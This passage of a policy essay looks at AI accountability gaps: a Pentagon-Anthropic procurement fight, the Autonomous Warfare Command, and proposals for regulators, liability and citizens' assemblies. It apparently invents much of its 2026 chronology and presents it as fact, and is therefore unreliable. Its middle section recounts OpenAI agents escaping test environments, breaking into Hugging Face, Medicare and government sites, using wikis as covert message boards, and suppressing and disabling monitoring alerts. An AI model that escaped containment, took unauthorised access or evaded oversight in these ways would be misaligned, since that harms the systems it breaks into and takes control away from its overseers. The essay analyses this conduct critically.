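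Fried's complaint about vague terms applies to both limits. Some air-defence systems already fire without a human decision, and there is no agreement on how much information about Americans counts as "mass" surveillance. If one company is allowed to settle such questions, another could decide that its software should not help a particular ally, much as Musk did with Starlink in Crimea.

Anthropic's case is just as serious. A company knows how its product fails, and it should not have to supply it for a use it believes will kill the wrong people. Nor should it have to supply it for a use it thinks is illegal, since "all lawful uses" lets the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, from whom the Pentagon could have had everything it wanted.

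Officials tried to damage Anthropic's business with other customers. If a government can do that to a company that publicly explains its refusal, other people who know about a danger have a good reason to keep quiet. A group of 38 people who work on AI told Judge Lin's court that the ban would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Being free to speak openly about these risks is especially important because few people outside the labs understand what the models can do.

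These two principles are compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon and Anthropic can then refuse each other's terms, and neither has a veto over the other. The principles conflict if only one lab has a model good enough for an important task, because that lab's refusal would stop the military from doing the task. Hegseth had said that he had many other vendors. He was entitled to drop Anthropic, but his statement does little to justify the wider ban.

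Neither principle gives Congress a role, although Congress decides much of what is lawful. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress has asked for an annual report on these weapons and to be notified if the directive changes.

The law on surveillance also has gaps. Agencies can buy some commercial data about Americans, such as location records from phone apps, without the warrant they would need to demand it from a phone company. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon and other agencies collect large amounts of data, and that AI could make this data dangerous. "Any lawful use" therefore lets the executive branch decide what to do wherever Congress has not legislated, while Anthropic's terms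 would apply a private company's rule there. Congress could pass a law on either subject that bound the Pentagon and every supplier, and legislators would have to defend it to voters.

### What secrecy hides

Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the military to find out whether it keeps to such limits. The armed services and intelligence committees of Congress can hold closed hearings and demand documents, and the committees that approve the defence budget can withhold money. But they depend on officials to tell them what to ask about, and members usually can't disclose what they learn. The Pentagon's inspector general can also investigate, but a president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. Courts can review an operation only if somebody sues, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

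Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic show how little a formal report may contain. Section 3252, the law he used against the company, requires the secretary to notify congressional committees of the risk and the basis for the decision. Lin found that the letters didn't describe what less intrusive measures Hegseth had considered, although he had to address that question before imposing the ban.

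Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Judge Lin, the government's record didn't show whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of using it or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless described a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, and counted that dispute as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

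After months of litigation, the public still doesn't know what Claude did in that operation. Anthropic may not know either, since it cannot see the military's prompts. The company can enforce its usage policy only by objecting when it hears of a breach. Michael treated even a question as evidence of hostility, so other suppliers will probably be slower to ask questions.

Public statements about the war in Iran were not much more informative. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans make the final decisions. That could describe an officer who spends an hour checking a proposed target, or one who approves dozens in that time. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how long each review took and how often the officer rejected the software's suggestion. The military could publish these figures some months later without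 revealing any targets.

### A new command and slow diplomacy

Hegseth wants the armed forces to use many more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets out the timetable, according to the trade publication DefenseScoop (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders want to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October.

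Congress must authorise a new command of this kind by law, so it could set conditions on how the command buys and uses AI, such as requiring regular reports on how often people overrule the software. But the memo says that if no legislation comes, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then build much of the organisation by delegating to it powers he already has. Congress would still control its budget, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander.

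The command will mostly deal with drones, many of which don't need a frontier model. But it may get its own authority to buy, and a large buyer that specialises in autonomous systems would have more reason than the rest of the Pentagon to insist on terms like those Anthropic refused.

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

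If the United States joined a binding treaty, the labs' contracts for "any lawful use" would no longer cover weapons that the treaty banned, and no company would have to renegotiate. A non-binding text would leave those contracts unchanged.

Some observers want to move the talks on autonomous weapons to a forum where no country has a veto. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s, and produced a treaty each time. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and if they also stayed out of one on autonomous weapons, it would not cover two of the countries most likely to build them. Even so, a lab that sells to the militaries of member countries would have to follow the treaty's rules there, and might find it harder to explain to its staff and customers why it ignored those rules at home.

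## How accountability gaps arise between the actors

Every actor described so far answers to somebody. Dario Amodei answers to a board, Pete Hegseth to Congress and the courts, and a hyperscaler's managers to their shareholders. There is still an accountability gap when a decision has large public effects but no forum has the information, authority and independence to call anyone to account for it.

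### Six kinds of gap

The first example in the table is invented, and the others come from cases already described.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | A person whose own share in the decision is large enough to blame | Ten engineers each approve a small, harmless change, and together the changes switch off an alarm |
| No forum with authority | Anyone entitled to demand an explanation | Businesses left out of Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 had no public body to appeal to |
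| A forum without information | Knowledge of what happened | Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic did not describe the milder measures he had considered |
| A forum that cannot impose a consequence | A penalty the actor would mind | An independent evaluator can warn about a model but cannot stop its release |
| A forum with a stake in the outcome | Independence | The OpenAI Foundation oversees a company in which it held about $167 billion of equity and share rights |
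| A forum that answers to different people | A say for those affected | Congress can question officials about the June export order, but Europeans who lost access cannot vote for Congress |

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about the moral responsibility of public officials. He rejected two of the solutions that Bovens lists, because blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole group lets each member feel that the fault lies mostly with the others. Thompson held that sharing a decision with others is no excuse in itself, and asked instead whether a particular person's act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

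The problem of many hands concerns the actor, while the other five gaps concern the forum. Distinguishing the gaps is useful because fixing one may not help close another. For example, a regulator that already receives excellent reports but cannot punish anyone gains little from more reports.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) escaped OpenAI's training and testing environments and entered other organisations' systems. The best-known attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to a lawsuit California later filed (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

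In the other serious case, agents entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. They did not reach anyone's medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

| Stage | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | About two and a half days in July | 18 June |
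| Discovery | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI learned days later that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI found it in mid-August |
| Notice to the victim | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 10 September, by email to a public inbox |
| Publication | Hugging Face in mid-July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| Consequence | Lawsuits on 29 September and 16 November | Apology on 28 September, questions from lawmakers on 6 October, plans for a regulator on 10 November |

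OpenAI had reason to investigate sooner. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an OpenAI presentation to show that agents had caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems by 4 July. After investigating, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and only then learned who had attacked it.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old activity after the July attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) calculates that Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for roughly the last four weeks of that time. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation before sending a full account, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings. Australia's deputy leader, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the breach.

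The Australian government was also slow. Its staff read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber-security agency four days later and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

AI agents also targeted US government websites. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack a Department of Education site, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. Five days later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, described further attempts by AI agents, including a failed one on Canada's national archive, but found no case in the records they searched in which an agent had obtained non-public information.

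OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had been using wiki sites as message boards, but only after a news agency had reported that the agents had taken over a German wiki (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)).

### The warnings and the company's account

On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attacks because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the newspaper's account, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the reply was that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security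 measures.

Some staff had raised concerns about security even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The emails identified the weakness that made an attack on Hugging Face hard to notice, and executives had a chance to act on them, though none of this proves that anyone foresaw such an attack. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously.

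Since July, OpenAI has published a technical report on the attacks, released on 26 August, commissioned a separate independent report and notified dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its own response, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disagrees. His complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Both descriptions could be partly true, since the exact attack may have been new while the lack of monitoring was not. OpenAI also objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

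### The six gaps in this case

Many people had a role in the tests. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. By Thompson's standard, the emails matter a lot because an executive who read them cannot claim ignorance.

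Calling an AI agent "rogue" shifts responsibility to the model. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a legal charity relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. But the rule makes the company liable without identifying a responsible person. The charity and the state both sued OpenAI's foundation and its business, and neither named an executive.

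No public body was responsible for approving or stopping these tests. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but the company had not yet released these models. The board could have intervened if someone had told it in time. Laws that require labs to report incidents apply only once something has gone wrong. Australia had no AI safety regulator, and announced in November that it would create one and make AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

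Even the official with the best access had little information. Bonta's office has met OpenAI's senior managers every quarter under the agreement of October 2025, and it served a subpoena on 30 September. His complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, and "thwarted" the investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check that without a list.

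OpenAI itself may not have a complete list of incidents, since even honest staff can't report those its monitoring missed. In early October, the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Some of the forums that did learn what had happened could do little about it. Australian lawmakers questioned OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the breach (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)). The session could embarrass OpenAI and lead to a new law, but the lawmakers could not order the company to change its tests in California.

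A Californian judge could, which makes Bonta's suit much more threatening. The fines may be small, though. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the judge treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about what OpenAI took in every 15 minutes in 2025. But the judge might instead count each person misled by a false safety claim as a violation, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct.

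Several of the bodies to which the companies answer had a stake in the outcome. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is tied up in the business, and it is now a defendant too. Under the White House accord, signed on the day the charity sued, future audit reports would go to the companies' own boards. Federal officials were in an odd position because agents had targeted government websites while the administration was urging the labs to go faster. Australia also has an interest because it hopes to attract AI data centres.

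Finally, the people affected mostly have no say in the forum with the most power. Australians can't vote for California's attorney general, and he has no duty to seek compensation for them. They may still benefit from his suit, because the agents also acted outside California and an order to contain agents better would protect systems everywhere. But if Bonta settled for money and a promise about advertising, Australians would have no way to object.

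### Whether the gap is overstated

In the five months after the Hugging Face attack, journalists exposed the staff warnings, outside researchers found more incidents, a parliament questioned an executive and a state went to court. It is reasonable to conclude from this that the labs already answer to plenty of people, provided that OpenAI faced consequences beyond the public learning what it had done.

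Journalists and researchers imposed no penalties themselves, but the facts they uncovered made penalties from others harder to avoid. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident because reporters had found it, and its executives will probably have to explain the warning emails in court. This scrutiny is useful, but it depends on employees being willing to leak and on agents leaving traces that outsiders can find.

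Share prices had no comparable effect because OpenAI has no listed shares. Even a listed company may learn the wrong lesson from investors. When Nvidia's shares fell sharply in November, there was pressure to bring back the chief executive but no need to answer the government's security concerns publicly.

OpenAI itself chose the largest loss so far. By the end of September, according to the Chinese summary, the company had paused training of its most advanced model and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. This partly supports the objection, because bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits probably influenced the decision. But these steps are weaker than a penalty, because OpenAI decided how long to pause and what to give up, and it could recover much of the lost revenue with its next model.

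The suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October are a better test, because these officials have real power to penalize OpenAI. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and endangering children. They say ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They want damages, penalties and changes to the product. OpenAI points to parental controls and other protections for young users, and says rules should apply to the whole industry. Florida had sued in June and, unlike Bonta, also named Altman personally (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

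These officials do well on the five-question test. They can make OpenAI hand over documents and ask a court for penalties, and voters can remove them at the next election. They belong to both parties, though seven of the eight are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Similar cases against Meta show that such suits can become expensive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, whereas Newsroom America says the same legal approach won $942 million. The two figures presumably cover different things. The larger one exceeds OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But the eight states suing OpenAI have less bargaining power than the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and a case of this kind can take years.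 By early December, OpenAI had incurred legal fees and lost some reputation because of the suits, but no court had ordered it to pay or change anything.

The suits also fit some harms better than others. Consumer-protection law mostly concerns what a company sells and what it tells customers. It clearly covers a teenager in Iowa who uses ChatGPT, but not an Australian whose government had a server entered by an AI agent. Some of the states also ask courts to restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. If a judge agreed, a public forum would for once control what a lab may train. Judges may well hesitate to do that, because these laws were written to deal with misleading advertisements.

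So the objection is fairly strong for products that millions of people use, because those users live in states whose officials can sue. It is much weaker for a lab's internal tests, which outsiders usually learn about only after an accident, and weaker still for people abroad.

### Each actor against the five questions

The matrix applies the five-question test to one decision by each kind of actor. SpaceX has the right to end its contracts with Anthropic but has not done so.

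| Actor and decision | Who decides? | Must they explain it? | To whom? | Can that forum impose a consequence? | Do the people affected have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab: OpenAI tests agents it cannot contain | Its executives | Yes, now that California has sued | A court and the attorney general | Yes, but it had not by early December | Californians do; Australians don't |
| Cloud provider: SpaceX gives Anthropic 90 days' notice | SpaceX, in practice Musk | Not publicly | SpaceX's board and shareholders | Hardly, since Musk holds most of the votes | No |
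| Investor: MGX decides whether to fund a lab again | Its managers | Only to those above them | Abu Dhabi's rulers | Yes | No |
| White House: Trump presses Nvidia to reinstate Huang | Trump | Hardly at all | Congress and voters | Only with great difficulty | American voters, indirectly |
| Military: Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Hegseth | Yes | Courts and committees of Congress | Yes, though the courts disagreed | American voters, indirectly |

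The cloud provider and the investor do worst on the last question, even though both can affect how fast a lab grows. Their decisions look like ordinary business, so nobody has set up a public forum for them. The military does better than its secrecy would suggest, but only because Anthropic had the money and the motive to sue. If a supplier had given in without suing, the courts would have had no case to review.

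One kind of gap spans several rows. If a court asks OpenAI's executives why the tests had to keep to the release schedule, they could mention rivals about to release, investors waiting for a return, and a government that wants to win the AI race. Some of that would be true, but by Thompson's standard it would not excuse them, because nobody forced them to keep the date and they could have paid for better monitoring. The investors, the rivals and the White House are not defendants, however, so a ruling against OpenAI would not hold them accountable for their part.

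## Proposals for attaching responsibility to power

Reformers want laws and institutions that would have a broader effect than a lawsuit against one lab, and some of them have had a real chance of success since the November midterms. Their plans address different gaps. For example, outside testing would supply missing information, and citizens' assemblies would give a say to people who have none.

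### Duties in law and outside testing

House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. The bill would require labs to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The government would also assign testers to check a model before a lab releases it or uses it broadly inside the company, according to Kornbluh.

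Under the White House accord, by contrast, each lab picks its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013, suggests how much this matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that a factory met the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories polluted less. An auditor picked by an AI lab has the same reason to please its client, although a model is harder to measure than pollution.

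Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give technical, security and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Kornbluh compares this to biosafety levels, under which scientists may handle the deadliest viruses only in the most tightly sealed laboratories. Unlike a scientist working with a known virus, an AI lab often learns what a model can do only after training it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments therefore use computing power as a first guess, and look more closely at models whose training takes more than about 10²⁶ operations. Officials could use that guess to set a model's initial hazard level, then raise or lower the level after testing the model.

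An expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommends that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest labs and that labs prove their shutdown procedures work. Under its plan, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that summaries of the Californian and federal plans do not specify what evidence would justify such an order.

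The same article reports that a revised FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would add civil penalties for near misses. If the penalty falls on the near miss itself rather than on hiding it, staff will have a reason to keep quiet. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report their unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

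In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- a risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally;
- compulsory testing by the government or organisations it licenses, with a government power to block both releases and training;
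- outside evaluators inside each lab, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help to build the next one;
- limits on how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

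The charge is mostly wrong because the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A hospital that adapts a small model would not need a resident evaluator. The waiting period would also hold back the lab with the strongest model more than the labs chasing it, so a leading company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to want it. Sacks has a better case about a newcomer just reaching the frontier, which would face all the burdens at once. Exempting small models also carries a risk, as VandeHei and Allen point out, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

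A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October gives better grounds for suspicion. According to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the Commerce Department could have blocked a release only by persuading a judge that it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents would probably not have met that threshold, and they happened during tests, before any release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

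Safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei's November plan is much stronger, so the criticism may have worked, though only because somebody leaked the text. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would rather not let Amodei set the pace at all, because Anthropic is winning the race that he wants to slow. A law that Congress wrote in public would answer that objection better than another promise.

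### An agency that can refuse

Somebody has to read the labs' reports and act on them. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operator of a nuclear plant must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is acceptably safe. Belfield suggests that a lab submit one before a large training run, setting out the abilities it expects the model to have, its security and its plans for testing. In time, the lab might have to wait for the regulator's approval before starting.

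Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The main AI bills risk repeating the mistake of combining those roles. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.

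Agencies that approve products can be slow. The Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, and competitors usually overtake a frontier model in less time than that. Delay is also safer for a reviewer's career, because reviewers get blamed for approving something harmful, while few people notice when a useful product arrives late.

Deadlines would help, but only if missing one had consequences. Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect automatically when the agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it set dates after which companies could no longer bury certain untreated wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written standards for them. Companies that might have lobbied for delay then needed the agency to finish on time. A similar default for AI would give the labs a reason to want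 a well-staffed regulator.

### Liability and the right to sue

People who suffer a harm notice it even when a regulator may not. According to Kornbluh, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. Kelly would hold companies liable if they knowingly hid serious risks. Under either rule, the warnings that OpenAI's staff emailed to executives would be valuable evidence. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate House draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages. Kornbluh would also let citizens sue to enforce safety rules, as the Clean Air Act has done since 1970.

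Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a test has one chance in a thousand of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a $3 billion precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $1.5 billion, and its shareholders do better if it skips the precaution.

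Compulsory insurance can reduce the problem. American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and to pay into a shared pool after a serious accident, though it also caps what they owe. An insurer that had to cover a lab would want to inspect it first, and could charge more for careless testing. Liability also works fairly well for foreigners. An Australian can often sue a Californian company in California, although a judge may decide that the case belongs in Australia.

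### Bans and pauses

Damages do little good after an irreversible disaster. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

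The history of arms control suggests that bans work best when cheating is visible. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere held up well, partly because countries could detect one another's explosions. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly ran an enormous programme. Belfield argues that training a frontier model would be hard to hide because it takes huge data centres and chips from a concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods under international control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Inspectors could also send cryptographic challenges to random chips, since a chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run.

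A ban on self-improvement would be harder to enforce. Labs already use AI for much of their own research, so the ban would have to define how much AI assistance to allow.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. This is a good argument against an American pause but a weaker one against an international agreement. Belfield suggests barring countries without certified safety rules from importing advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join such an agreement. China would have less reason to join than most countries because it makes some of its own chips, though far fewer than it could use.

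VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

### Separating the layers of the industry

Testing rules and bans for labs mostly don't cover cloud providers and investors. Congress could forbid a company from being a lab's supplier, investor and competitor at the same time, as Google is for Anthropic. It did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A railway that owned a coal mine could otherwise leave competing mines short of wagons.

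Separation might make the race worse, though. If Google had to sell DeepMind, the lab would need outside money and would face the same pressure to release models as Anthropic does. Separation also wouldn't give outsiders any new right to an explanation, because the smaller companies would still answer mainly to their shareholders.

A milder rule would let cloud companies own labs but bar them from reading a competitor's technical data or favouring their own lab when chips are short. This would avoid most of the disruption of a forced sale, but someone would have to watch for breaches, whereas a completed sale needs very little supervision. Courts are unlikely to order a break-up under existing law, given that Judge Mehta let Google keep even its browser.

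### Public computing power

Governments can also build their own data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That is about 5% of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. The Commission has described a gigafactory as holding around 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip matched Google's TPUv7, which is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, the seven sites would have the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Europe would still need foreign chips, which the US government could restrict.

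Public money alone doesn't give the public a say. A publicly funded gigafactory that rented its chips to the highest bidder would operate like any other cloud company. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) looks for a better arrangement in the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. She found communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without ruining them. Her findings challenged the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. The communities she studied had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small, and most people affected by the rules could help to change them.

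At a public data centre, the members might be universities, hospitals and small companies. A member that broke the rules would first lose a few hours of computing time, and only later its membership. BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers, trained an openly licensed language model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The model never rivalled the best commercial ones, and Garrido-Merchán lists the shortage of compute and members who take without contributing among the main limits on such projects. But a public data centre could be useful even if it were well behind the frontier, for example by letting independent researchers check what the labs report about their models.

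### Public ownership

Belfield goes much further and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies at secure sites, and eventually merge the remaining projects into this one. Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, shows that governments can share a dangerous technology for a long time. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to the venture in 1970, and a committee of the three governments still supervises it. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs that he later used in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

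A joint project would give citizens of the partner countries some say through their own governments. If one had existed in June 2026 and each partner had held a veto, Washington could not have cut off European users on its own. But if a single project owned all frontier AI, a partner that disagreed with the others could only block the work or give in, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon could each go elsewhere after their disagreement.

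### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a random sample of people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed. France's climate convention, which had 150 members, made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the members later gave his government's response 3.3 out of 10.

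Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow and trained a model on the results. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own rules and showed less bias in tests. Anthropic later used a principle on disability rights from the exercise in its commercial models, but the company decided which principles to keep.

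Assembly members would probably be poor judges of whether a safety test was adequate, and the organisers could sway them by choosing which experts spoke. The members are better suited to questions of value, such as whether police should be able to use AI to search everyone's location records. An assembly could also include people who will never vote in an American election, since drawing a few hundred names from many countries is practical.

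### The danger of a stronger state

Most of these proposals give more power to governments, and two events in 2026 are good reasons to hesitate. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order with almost no explanation, and Pete Hegseth tried to cut off much of the company's business after it publicly refused his terms. An administration that could license every frontier model would have more leverage than either of these actions gave it. Unlike the labs, which compete with one another, it would also have no rival within the country.

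But officials did these things under laws that already exist. Rejecting new laws would leave them with the same powers and no better procedures.

American mine safety law shows how a government can act quickly and still explain itself. Under a 1977 act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the area at once. The order has to describe the danger in detail, and the mine's operator can challenge it before a separate commission. A similar rule would have let the Commerce Department act against Anthropic on a Friday evening but required it to give its reasons and defend them. The department could publish a version of those reasons without the classified details.

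Some of the plans contain parts of this. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to go through a "well-defined administrative process", and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and limit its emergency power to serious and immediate dangers. Anthropic's leaked draft protected companies most, by requiring a judge's approval first, but getting approval could be too slow in an emergency. None of these procedures would help much if officials could still use export controls instead, so Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to stop a release on safety grounds.

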